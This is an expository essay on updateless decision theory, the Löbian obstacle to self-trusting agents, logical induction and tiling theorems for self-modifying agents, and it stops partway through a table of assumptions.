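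Updateless agents give weight to worlds that their observations have ruled out. In Dai's formulation, the agent has preferences about what happens in every world on its list, and an observation does not remove a world from the list. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of the agent as a utilitarian about its possible selves, who accepts a loss of $10 for one of them so that another can gain $100. On this view the agent is consistent, and paying is no stranger than making a sacrifice for someone else. But the view gives a person who cares only about what actually happens little reason to pay.

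### Relying on an ignorant prior

An updateless agent always judges its policies by the beliefs it had before it learned anything. The standard examples hide how difficult this is, because whoever describes the problem also supplies a suitable prior. In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows that the coin landed heads, and we imagine an earlier time when it considered heads and tails equally likely. A real agent would start with a much broader prior and would have to learn that it was facing Omega.

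*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong. The agent's prior gives some weight, w, to a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They will reward the agent if its policy is to behave on Earth as an updating agent would. If the reward is $200, refusing Omega on Earth adds 200w to the policy's value and paying adds 45(1 − w), so the agent refuses if w is above about 0.18. If the reward is $1 million, the agent refuses if w is above about one in 22,000.

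The agent may have lived on Earth for years and be certain that it isn't in Lizard World, but this certainty doesn't change its policy. Other imaginary creatures could reward it for other strange behaviour, so an agent with a broad prior might spend its life obeying them.

A defender can reply that ordinary Bayesian agents face similar trouble. Such an agent might avoid apples all its life because it thinks a god may reward this after death. The cases differ somewhat, though, because this agent has seen nothing that rules out the god, while the agent on Earth has seen conclusive evidence that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent that updated on that evidence would ignore the lizards from then on.

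Demski also imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own world only for a good reason, namely a larger gain elsewhere. The critic adds that an agent has to trust its prior, since by its own lights nothing else describes the world better. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good one. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones even though it can't yet say what they will be.

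One possible repair is to limit how much the prior lets results in one world depend on the agent's behaviour in another. The critic objects that this would require the agent to deceive itself unless the same limit holds in reality. Demski concedes that it might not, but compares the limit to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that the environment contains no traps. The real world does contain traps, but an agent can't safely explore without assuming something like this.

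### The same coin every week

Suppose Omega returns every week with the same offer, always based on the original toss, which landed heads. If the toss had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $100 every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. An updateless agent pays every week, because each payment adds as much to the value of the policy as the first did. After two years it has paid more than $1,000, although it has always known that the coin landed heads.

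Demski expects many readers to feel increasingly foolish as they imagine paying week after week. He suggests that those who don't imagine Omega using a digit of π instead of a coin. The agent then keeps paying because of what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been different.

He describes a compromise called Eventual Learning. At each step, the agent makes updateless choices using a prior that it has updated on all but its most recent observations, so it eventually updates on every observation. If the delay is ten weeks, an agent that learned the result of the toss in the first week pays for ten weeks and then refuses. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent has not yet updated on the latest result, so it pays every time.

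The drawback is time inconsistency. Before the single toss, the agent can see that it will stop paying after ten weeks and that stopping will lose it an average of $45 a week from then on, so it would want to bind itself to keep paying. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent may never learn what problem it faces, even though the usual arguments for UDT assume that it has. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

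Defenders of updatelessness can accept that the agent should pay forever. If the original bargain was good and every week repeats it, it is still good. The growing discomfort may come only from the size of the total loss, since Omega could have asked for all the payments at once. A commenter on the post takes the middle position that an agent should keep using its prior about physical events such as coin tosses but should learn about logical facts such as the digits of π.

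Another approach is to treat the choice as a bargain between the agent's possible selves. In *Nash bargaining*, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Demski gives a toy calculation, shown here with smaller sums. The agent starts with $50, and Omega will visit five times about the same toss. With no agreement, each self would have nothing.

| Times the agent would pay | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
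|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 150 | 40 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 30 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 350 | 20 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 550 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, because the product falls sharply as the self that sees heads runs out of money. Demski presents this as a sketch and admits that the self that sees heads only loses by paying, so it would have no reason to make the bargain unless it gained something elsewhere.

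*Open-minded updatelessness* changes the prior instead of the method. The agent remains updateless about facts such as how a coin landed, but it can revise its prior if it comes to think that a different one is right. Suppose the agent is undecided between a prior that gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.001. If it mixes the two equally and never revises the mixture, Lizard World has a weight of about 0.25, and with a reward of $200 the agent refuses to pay Omega. If it reflects further and decides that 0.001 is right, it pays. Seeing heads would not justify such a revision, because the agent can still agree that the coin was fair.

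Demski supports this by imagining designers who have to give an updateless agent a prior. They want to give it their own but can't write it down exactly. If they had narrowed it to two candidates, they would want the agent to find out which was correct and use it, rather than compromise between them forever. Demski argues that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

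The proposal has no precise rule for which discoveries should change the prior. It also can't be safe in every case, since a predictor could reward agents that never revise their priors just as easily as it could reward agents that pay. The commenter who distinguished logic from physics makes the more general point that no agent can both learn everything and remain perfectly updateless, so an agent risks losing either what it could have learned or what its prior would have protected.

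### Choosing everything at once

UDT 1.1 also requires an enormous calculation. Suppose the agent makes ten choices between two actions and receives one of two possible observations after each. A policy needs an action for each of the 1,023 sequences of observations that can precede a choice, so there are 2^1,023 policies, or about 10^308. Nested maximisation examines only about a million branches, but it chooses an action separately after each history, and the agent cannot do this when an action after one observation can affect the results after another.

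Dai described his original method as a search through all the options only to keep the explanation simple, and he expected a practical agent to find a cleverer method. In many problems, only a few responses affect one another, as with the two button presses. The agent could choose those together and the rest separately, but it would first have to discover which responses affect one another.

An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start has no later decisions to trust, because it has already made them all. Demski and colleagues also object that this is unrealistic for any powerful agent, which will have to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore find UDT 1.0 more promising, despite its trouble with the buttons, and have proved that an agent using it would not want to modify itself if such coordination problems do not arise. This agent can't work out in advance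 everything it will later do, so it needs a more general reason to rely on its later self.

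## Can an agent prove that its later self is safe to rely on?

A proof of safety would be the strongest reason an agent could have to rely on its later self. But the later self may know more or reason better, so the agent can't base the proof on an exact list of the later self's actions.

In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to expect that it would try to win and play well.

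The Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, extends this to any agent that designs another. The agent has to approve its successor without knowing the successor's exact choices, so it must base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses. The successor could be a new machine, a rewritten version of the agent, or the agent itself after another minute of thought. A chess player who expected to start aiming for a loss if she kept thinking would stop and move, even though she couldn't predict her exact thoughts.

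Nested maximisation violates this principle because it works out the later self's action after every possible history. An agent that follows the principle can only make claims such as "whatever my later self does, it will be safe".

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, asked whether an agent could prove that its later self is safe to rely on. A design *tiles* if an agent with that design does not want to give its successors a different one. The agent in the paper takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal or, at worst, change nothing that matters.

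The agent writes its proofs in a mathematical theory T, which consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. T includes ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to express claims about proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any such string.

Suppose the agent looks after a vase. Write Safe(b) for "action b will not lead to a broken vase", and □φ for "T proves φ". The agent is considering a successor that uses the same rule and the same theory, and it reasons as follows:

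1. The successor's design lets it take an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes action b, then □Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So if the successor takes action b, then Safe(b).

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the design, and line 2 follows from it. But T cannot prove line 3 unless it also proves that every action is safe, including throwing the vase across the room. Line 3 looks harmless because the agent itself acts on proofs in T all the time.

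### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any claim φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can prove φ itself. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that throwing the vase is safe, then throwing it is safe", then T could prove that throwing the vase is safe.

The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L states that if T proves L, then φ is true. Standard methods for encoding sentences as numbers guarantee that such a sentence exists. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T can then prove each of these lines:

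1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T proves line 1 and can also prove that it is able to reason from L to what follows from L.
3. □L → □□L, because if a proof of L exists, T can check it and so prove that it exists.
4. □L → □φ, because a proof of "□L → φ" and a proof of □L together make a proof of φ.
5. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
6. □L → φ, from lines 4 and 5.
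7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L states.
8. □L, because the lines so far are a proof of L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument never uses the meaning of φ, so it also applies when φ is false. Let φ be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* summarises as saying that no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency.

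The agent can still rely on any proof it has seen. For example, once it has a proof that carrying the vase is safe, it can carry the vase. But it has no way to rely on proofs that only its successor will find. It could search for those proofs itself and approve only the actions they cover, but it would then be doing all of its successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

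The difficulty remains for agents with limited memory and time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that holds for such agents, though the original theorem concerns proofs of any length and a real agent can write only short ones.

Changing the definition of an acceptable action doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the agent calls an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and then takes any action that it can prove acceptable. It can now rely on its successor's proofs, because anything T proves acceptable is acceptable by definition. But this satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem, with "action b is acceptable" as φ. T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, so the agent may take any action, including throwing the vase.

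Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a rule that avoids the theorem by treating the agent's inner workings separately from the outside world. An action on the outside world must achieve the goal, and a change to the agent must leave it following the same two-part rule. The agent never has to conclude that its later actions will be safe, only that they will satisfy the rule. But an agent can get around this separation. If the rule forbids some change to its program, the agent could build a machine that makes the change from outside.

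### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses T₀, because line 3 is then about T₀ rather than the agent's own theory.

An agent that starts with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The T₀ agent can still look after the vase, but it can't approve any successor with a theory as strong as its own. In general, an agent that starts with Tₙ allows for n replacements. An agent that started a million levels up and replaced itself once a second would run out of levels in less than twelve days.

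This is a finite horizon on trust. The last agent still wants the vase to stay intact, but it has no proof that any successor would look after it. The horizon in nested maximisation is different, because there the agent stops counting what happens after the last step.

Starting infinitely high doesn't help. An agent that uses a theory containing the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest can approve a successor at any numbered level. But it has to choose a particular level, perhaps the billionth, and the chain from there is finite. Mathematicians use *ordinals* to continue counting beyond the infinite, and every descending series of ordinals ends.

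The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each step down. A well-known example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts one head at a time off a branching monster, and the monster responds by growing more and more copies of its remaining parts. The player always wins, whichever heads she cuts off. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. A theory with the axiom that everything ordinary arithmetic proves is true can prove it for all heights. An agent that used T₁ to reason about such problems would therefore approve a successor that could no longer solve them.

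### Keeping the theory as strong

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for constructions in which the successors' theories don't get weaker. They first tried reversing the order, so that each theory Tₙ has axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. No theory in this infinite series directly states that its own theorems are true.

In its plain form this series is inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. So if T₀ proves some claim about the vase, T₁ proves it too, and by the axioms of T₀ the claim must be true. T₀ can therefore prove that its own proofs about the vase are sound, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

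They repaired the series by adding a condition to the axiom:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

Here ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) is true for every n. An agent can confirm it for any particular n by decoding the number and checking the supposed proof. The agent with T₀ can therefore approve a successor with T₁, which can approve one with T₂, and so on without end. But the argument that raised every index by one needed a proof that ψ(n) holds for all n, and T₀ can't give one, because it would also prove that ZF is consistent.

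The proof that the repaired series is consistent starts by supposing that T₀ proves something false. The fault would have to lie in its reliance on T₁, so T₁ would also prove something false, and so would T₂ and every later theory. Each step requires ψ(n) to be true. This argument can be carried out in a theory only slightly stronger than ordinary arithmetic, so a contradiction in T₀ would yield a proof in that theory that ZF is consistent. The theory is too weak to prove that ZF is consistent, so T₀ contains no contradiction.

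An agent that reasons with T₀ would be falsely certain that standard mathematics contains a contradiction. T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if ψ(n) held for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, no ordinary number encodes such a contradiction, so the claim can be true only of the extra "numbers" that also explain the procrastination paradox. The agent will never come across one of these.

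The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, avoids this false belief. It uses one theory for every agent in the chain, with a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some whole number. The theory doesn't determine which number it is. The added axiom is:

If κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Suppose the successor acts only on a proof that its action will keep the vase intact for κ steps. If κ is positive, the parent can conclude that the action will do so for at least κ − 1 steps. The successor starts one step later than the parent, so the parent can add the present step and conclude that building the successor is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and rule as its own.

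The theory remains reliable with the axiom added, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom never applies, so the theory is as reliable as ordinary arithmetic, and everything it proves is true when κ is 0. This is what the axiom requires when κ is 1, so the theory is also reliable for κ = 1. That is what the axiom requires when κ is 2, and so on. Someone who follows this argument from outside the theory can conclude that the vase will stay intact for any number of steps.

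The agent itself can't draw that conclusion. It can prove only that the vase is safe for κ steps, and it is unclear what believing this would mean, since κ doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's world. The method also works only for goals of avoiding something at every step. "The vase will be intact for κ steps" makes sense for any κ, but the goal of eventually pressing a button can't be stated this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer both constructions as evidence that the obstacle can be overcome in principle, not as ways for a real agent to think.

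### Observations and better goals

These constructions leave out most of what makes later choices useful. A later self is useful largely because it will have seen things the agent can't know yet. The agent could check in advance that its later self would act safely after every possible observation, but with just 20 sensors that each read on or off, there are more than a million cases to check.

Instead, the parent could prove that the successor's sensors are accurate and that it reasons correctly from whatever they show. To state this in general, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had to move from arithmetic to ZF. An agent that approves such a parent needs a theory stronger than ZF, and an agent that approves that agent needs a still stronger one, so the descending chain returns. They thought parametric polymorphism would probably solve this but had no proof.

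The agent's goal is also simpler than a utility function, because an action either achieves it or doesn't. An agent could instead accept any action whose expected utility exceeds some threshold, but it would then have no reason to prefer an excellent action to one that barely passes. Another option is to start with a default plan and switch whenever the agent can prove that a different plan is better. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that follows this rule and is supposed to save humanity from an asteroid. Its default is to do nothing, and the first alternative it considers would save 1,000 people and then shut the agent down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent switches to it and never considers a plan that would save everyone.

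Expected utility raises a further difficulty, because new information can change an action's expected utility. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The agent can prove that the bet is worth $30 on average, but if its successor learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth only $10. If the agent instead proves that an action is certain to be safe, nothing its successor learns can make that conclusion false, as long as the axioms are true.

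### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for some years treated stable self-improvement as a central problem in making AI safe. Paul Christiano questioned this priority in a post on the website Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He accepted that there were open philosophical questions about how an agent should reason when it is uncertain about logic. He also noted that an agent that can't trust its own reasoning seems to have no reason even to value its own continued existence.

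Christiano argued for leaving the problem until later because, if people can build a first system that does what they want and is good at designing other systems, it will be better than they are at judging whether a new design is safe. Its successors will probably resemble it and rely on the same insights, so if it understands why they would be effective, it should also understand why it is effective itself. Christiano found it unlikely that such a system would know why it was so capable but be unable to work out why it had the right aims, especially with people available to explain.

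Defenders of the research replied that a machine specialised in mathematics and programming might become able to redesign itself well before it could tell whether the new version would keep its goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called a "competence gap". The machine might also change too quickly for people to help. One defender conceded that working ahead would be pointless if the first system was as good as all the mathematicians who might work on the problem, only faster, and did not modify itself before reaching that level. Another thought the real disagreement was whether anyone could build a first system that was both powerful enough for Christiano's plan and known to share its builders' goals.

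Christiano's argument can hold even if the obstacle is real, because a later reasoner might still solve it more easily. The argument depends on the order in which a system's abilities develop, which logic can't settle.

A more direct objection is that people predict their own behaviour all the time without Löb's theorem, and programmers routinely prove facts about programs although no general method can do so for every program. The theorem does not rule out such proofs by programmers. A programmer can prove that a program never divides by zero by checking the operations it performs. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the program acts on its own proofs and she has to conclude, in the same theory, that whatever it proves is true.

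The comparison with people is stronger, because they manage without proofs of any kind. One reply is that people don't modify themselves a billion times. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, we would expect about a thousand to fail. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any failure, the agent would need to keep the risk of each change to about one in 100 billion, and ordinary judgement is far less reliable than that. This is a good argument for requiring very strong evidence when an agent plans many changes, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because the agent could also make fewer changes, and a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about the hardware and the world.

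In a 2016 document on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a member of MIRI gave a different defence. He accepted that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he expected any general reasoner to face questions it couldn't answer by deduction in the time available, and he saw logic as a tool for developing a theory of how to handle that uncertainty. On this view, the proof-based agent is a simplified model, and the important question is whether agents that reason with probabilities face the same difficulty.

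### When the agent is only nearly certain

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem need not prevent an agent from trusting its later self, because the theorem's derivation breaks down if the agent has high confidence instead of proof and doesn't know its own probabilities exactly.

Suppose the agent accepts that any claim to which it gives a probability of at least 0.9 is true. Let L now state that if the agent gives L a probability of at least 0.9, then φ is true. To repeat the derivation, we suppose the agent gives L a probability of 0.9 and try to show that it must give φ at least 0.9 too. If the agent knew its own probabilities exactly, it would be certain that the condition in L was met, so it would have to be as confident of φ as of L. The rest of the derivation would then hold for any φ.

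But suppose the agent knows its probabilities only to within a tiny margin. It can be sure that its probability for L is above 0.899 without being sure that this probability is at least 0.9. If it gives a 0.5 chance to the probability being at least 0.9, the rules of probability require only that φ have a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. The agent's general trust in its confident beliefs then doesn't apply, and the derivation stops.

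This shows that one proof fails, but another might still succeed, as a commenter on the forum post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* pointed out. The answer in that discussion was that Christiano and colleagues had already proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and that the probabilistic theorem is false for any such assignment, so no other proof can establish it for them. Participants found no intuitive reason for the margin of error except that it blocks the theorem.

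An agent that avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem still needs a positive reason to rely on its successor. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, but point out that he didn't show that any such agent would tile.

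## Can an agent that reasons with probabilities come to trust its later self?

A later self may disagree with the present one simply because it has had more time to think. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this change, because it assumes that the agent already sees everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, and the laws of probability require the agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this standard. It needs another way to assign probabilities to claims it hasn't worked out, and a reason to expect those probabilities to improve with further thought.

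### Prices for mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a method called *logical induction*. The agent gives probabilities to claims in a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow but reliable process adds newly proved theorems to a list. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a claim a probability of 0.3, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 30 cents.

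A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This standard is weaker than avoiding every Dutch book. A trader with unlimited computing power could always profit from an agent that needs time to think.

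For example, the claims that a certain program will print 0 and that it will print 1 can't both be true. Suppose the agent keeps pricing such pairs at 60 cents a claim, although it could easily recognise the conflict. A trader can sell a share in each claim for a total of $1.20 and later pay out at most $1. It gains at least 20 cents on every pair, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the total price of such pairs close to $1 or below, even before it can run the programs. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 must approach 10%.

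Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a program that meets the condition. It gives each efficient trader a budget and scales down any trade that could exceed it. It combines the traders into one, with less and less weight on those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the open questions turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as traders change their orders gradually as prices change. The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the combined trader's total gain stays below that amount. This means no efficient trader can profit without limit, because the others can lose only a limited amount in total and so could not cancel out its gains.

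The program is far too slow to use. It also doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes.

### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor can gain some of the confidence in its own mathematical theory that an agent relying on proof can't have. If the theory is consistent, then for large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that no proof of up to 10^n symbols contains a contradiction. This also holds for length limits that grow much faster than 10^n. But the inductor never becomes certain that the theory is consistent for proofs of every length.

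An agent's beliefs about its own beliefs could still lead to paradox. Consider the claim "on day n, the price of this claim will be below 80 cents". Traders would buy at 50 cents, because the claim would be true, and sell at 90 cents, because it would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents and comes so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

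They also prove that the agent's present estimates approach the average of the estimates it expects to have later. As the misleading test of the unknown arm showed, this doesn't guarantee good decisions. Their self-trust property is more useful. Roughly, for any claim φ and probability p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If the agent supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a claim, then under that supposition it should now be at least about 95% confident of the claim, even if it finds the claim unlikely without the supposition. This is close to Dorst's Trust principle. A similar result for estimates of quantities is close to Total Trust, the condition for leaving every decision to an expert.

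The property needs a gradual boundary at p. Let φ be the claim "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that this probability will be exactly 0.5, φ must be false, so the agent should not defer to its later self. If it supposes only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5. The theorem therefore phases in the condition around p, so that a tiny difference in the later probability never matters much.

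These results concern claims and quantities that an efficient rule can list in advance. They do not yet show that the agent should leave its choices to its later self. To rely on those choices, the agent must also compare them with other ways of choosing, including some it will never try.

### From beliefs to choices

A restricted tiling theorem for logical inductors makes this comparison in a simple setting. At each step, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. Its utility is a computable, continuous function of the infinite sequence of actions alone. The agent estimates the utility of each action, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way afterwards, and takes the action with the higher estimate.

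The agent could instead let another program, B, choose for the next k steps. B must be efficient and can't consult the agent's probabilities. According to the theorem, under one main assumption, the agent will in the long run expect no gain from handing control to B.

Continuity makes later actions matter less and less, so any gain from B would eventually shrink to almost nothing even if B chose better. To avoid this trivial result, the theorem uses utility rescaled at every step so that the range still at stake always runs from 0 to 1.

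The main assumption is that the agent's estimate for "I take whichever action I choose" approaches its estimate for the better action. For example, if its estimate for the better action is 0.7, its estimate for its own choice must approach 0.7. This must hold even after a history in which B chose up to k of the actions, and there must be a computable bound on how slowly the estimates converge.

Write S(j) for the agent's present estimate of utility if B chooses for j steps and the agent chooses from then on. S(0) is its estimate if it keeps control throughout. B's next action is either 0 or 1, and the agent would take the better of the two, so S(1) is no higher than S(0). Now suppose that S(j) is no higher than S(0) for some j. The argument extends this to j + 1 as follows:

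1. Imagine that B has already chosen for j steps. The agent's later self compares B's next action with the action it would take itself.
2. The later self takes the action it scores higher, so it scores its own action at least as high as B's.
3. By the main assumption, it gives the same score to "I take whichever action I choose".
4. The agent's present estimates match the estimates it expects to have later. It therefore already expects S(j + 1) to be no higher than S(j).
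5. S(j) is no higher than S(0), so S(j + 1) is no higher than S(0) either.

Repeating this argument extends the agent's trust from one step to two, from two to three, and so on up to k.

Each comparison holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks over time. If the number of steps, k, is fixed, the agent can wait until all k errors are small. But suppose it wants to trust itself for n steps on day n, and the error for step j becomes small only on day j². On day 100, only the first ten errors are small, but the agent needs all 100 to be small. The hundredth error becomes small on day 10,000, but by then the agent needs 10,000 small errors. The theorem therefore covers any fixed number of steps, but not a number that grows over time.

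The main assumption partly explains self-trust and partly just states it. After a history that the agent produced, there is a reason to expect the assumption to hold in most environments. If the price of "whichever action I choose" differed from the price of the better action, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and profit when the agent took the better action. After a history that B produced, no trader can do this because the history never actually occurs, so the theorem has to assume that the agent's judgement is sound.

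### The long-distance swimmer

A second swimming example shows why trust over one step doesn't easily become trust over many. A swimmer wants to reach an island that keeps moving further away. She is confident that anyone who kept swimming would get there. But she isn't completely sure that she will keep swimming at each stroke instead of letting herself drown for some unknown reason, so she stays on land.

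Suppose that her doubts about each stroke are independent. Her chance of never giving up is then her confidence in a single stroke, multiplied by itself once for each stroke:

| Confidence in each stroke | 10 strokes | 100 strokes | 1,000 strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the earlier island example, staying is worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0. With these values, a confidence of 0.99 is enough for 68 strokes but not for 69.

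Even if the swimmer's doubts about her later strokes shrink to zero, they may shrink too slowly to leave her a good chance of finishing. If her doubts about successive strokes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, her chance of completing 99 strokes is only 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero with more strokes. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, her chance never falls below one half, however far she has to swim. Logical induction guarantees that certain errors shrink to zero, but not that they shrink fast enough to keep the total doubt small.

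A swimmer's doubts about each stroke need not be independent. If she is 99% sure that she has a steady character, and with such a character she would complete any number of strokes, then her confidence in finishing the whole swim is at least 99%. An agent might gain this kind of confidence from knowing how it chooses, but the step-by-step argument doesn't provide it.

### Memory, experience and hostile worlds

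The tiling theorem also assumes that the traders have a complete record of the agent's past actions. Without it, they might never find the claims that describe the agent's actual situation, because the number of possible histories doubles at every step.

The agent could instead record only its recent actions and assume that it chose the earlier ones in its usual way. Suppose it remembers ten steps and is considering letting B choose its actions for 20. After those 20 steps, the agent would remember B's last ten actions but assume that it had chosen the ten before them itself. It would be judging a history that never happened, so its opinion would not be evidence of what B had achieved. With a limited memory, the argument works only for periods the agent can remember in full.

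Lack of experience is a problem here, as it was on the island, because the agent will often have never rewritten its own program before. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the agent an explicit formula for utility, so the agent can calculate the utility any sequence of actions would have had.

Without the formula, the agent would have to estimate utility conditional on a long sequence of actions that it almost certainly won't take, which means dividing one small number by another. If the sequence has a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.1.

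Occasional random actions would keep these estimates well defined. The argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a related forum post, needs such actions, but it also relies on the agent always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The argument fails because an agent that sometimes acts at random doesn't always choose that option.

The formula makes utility depend only on the actions taken, so it excludes any environment that predicts the agent and responds to the prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover counterfactual mugging and similar problems, where the agent has the clearest reasons to want to change its later choices.

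The restrictions on B are also severe. The argument requires listing B's actions one at a time, which is impossible if B bases them on probabilities that the agent hasn't yet calculated. Even a program that looked at its surroundings before acting might take too much computation to simulate. The agent must predict in detail the choices of every alternative it rejects, though it doesn't have to do this for its own later choices. The theorem can't be used to compare the agent with a successor of similar ability.

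Finally, suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives 0 for the action the agent will take and 1 for the other. "Whichever action I choose" is worth 0, but the agent can't tell in advance which action it will take, so it values each at about 0.5, and the main assumption fails. If the environment goes on simulating the original program after the agent has rewritten itself, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself, because the new program can take the opposite action and get 1.

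### When does an agent want to change its later choices?

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later decision if it would not prefer to modify that decision when given the chance. They study agents that use the two updateless theories.

In this model, a self-modifying action always succeeds in fixing the agent's response to some other observation. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot could use a soldering iron on its own circuits or only pretend to.

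The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem's one assumption, Policy Fairness, is that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour that results from it. Under this assumption, an environment can punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. By Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

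Any tiling theorem needs an assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design. Policy Fairness describes the agent's beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't assume self-trust. But the theorem explains little about trust, because such an agent has no later decisions to rely on.

The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately. It adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, considered separately, looks at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation.

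The example of the red and green buttons violates the Policy Coordination assumption, because an agent that expects to choose red on the other occasion scores red higher, although choosing green both times is the better policy. Without this assumption, the agent would have a reason to switch to UDT 1.1. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent's decisions look good to it, which is why the agent trusts them. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say that it explains little about how an agent can trust itself.

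### Trust based on a decision rule

Their third theorem comes closer to an explanation, because the agent reasons about how it will choose. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five new ones.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes one response, to a different observation, and can't force further modifications. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying a later response is worth the same as pretending to modify it, given that the agent will respond in that way anyway. |
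| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but it need not know which actions the rule will select. |
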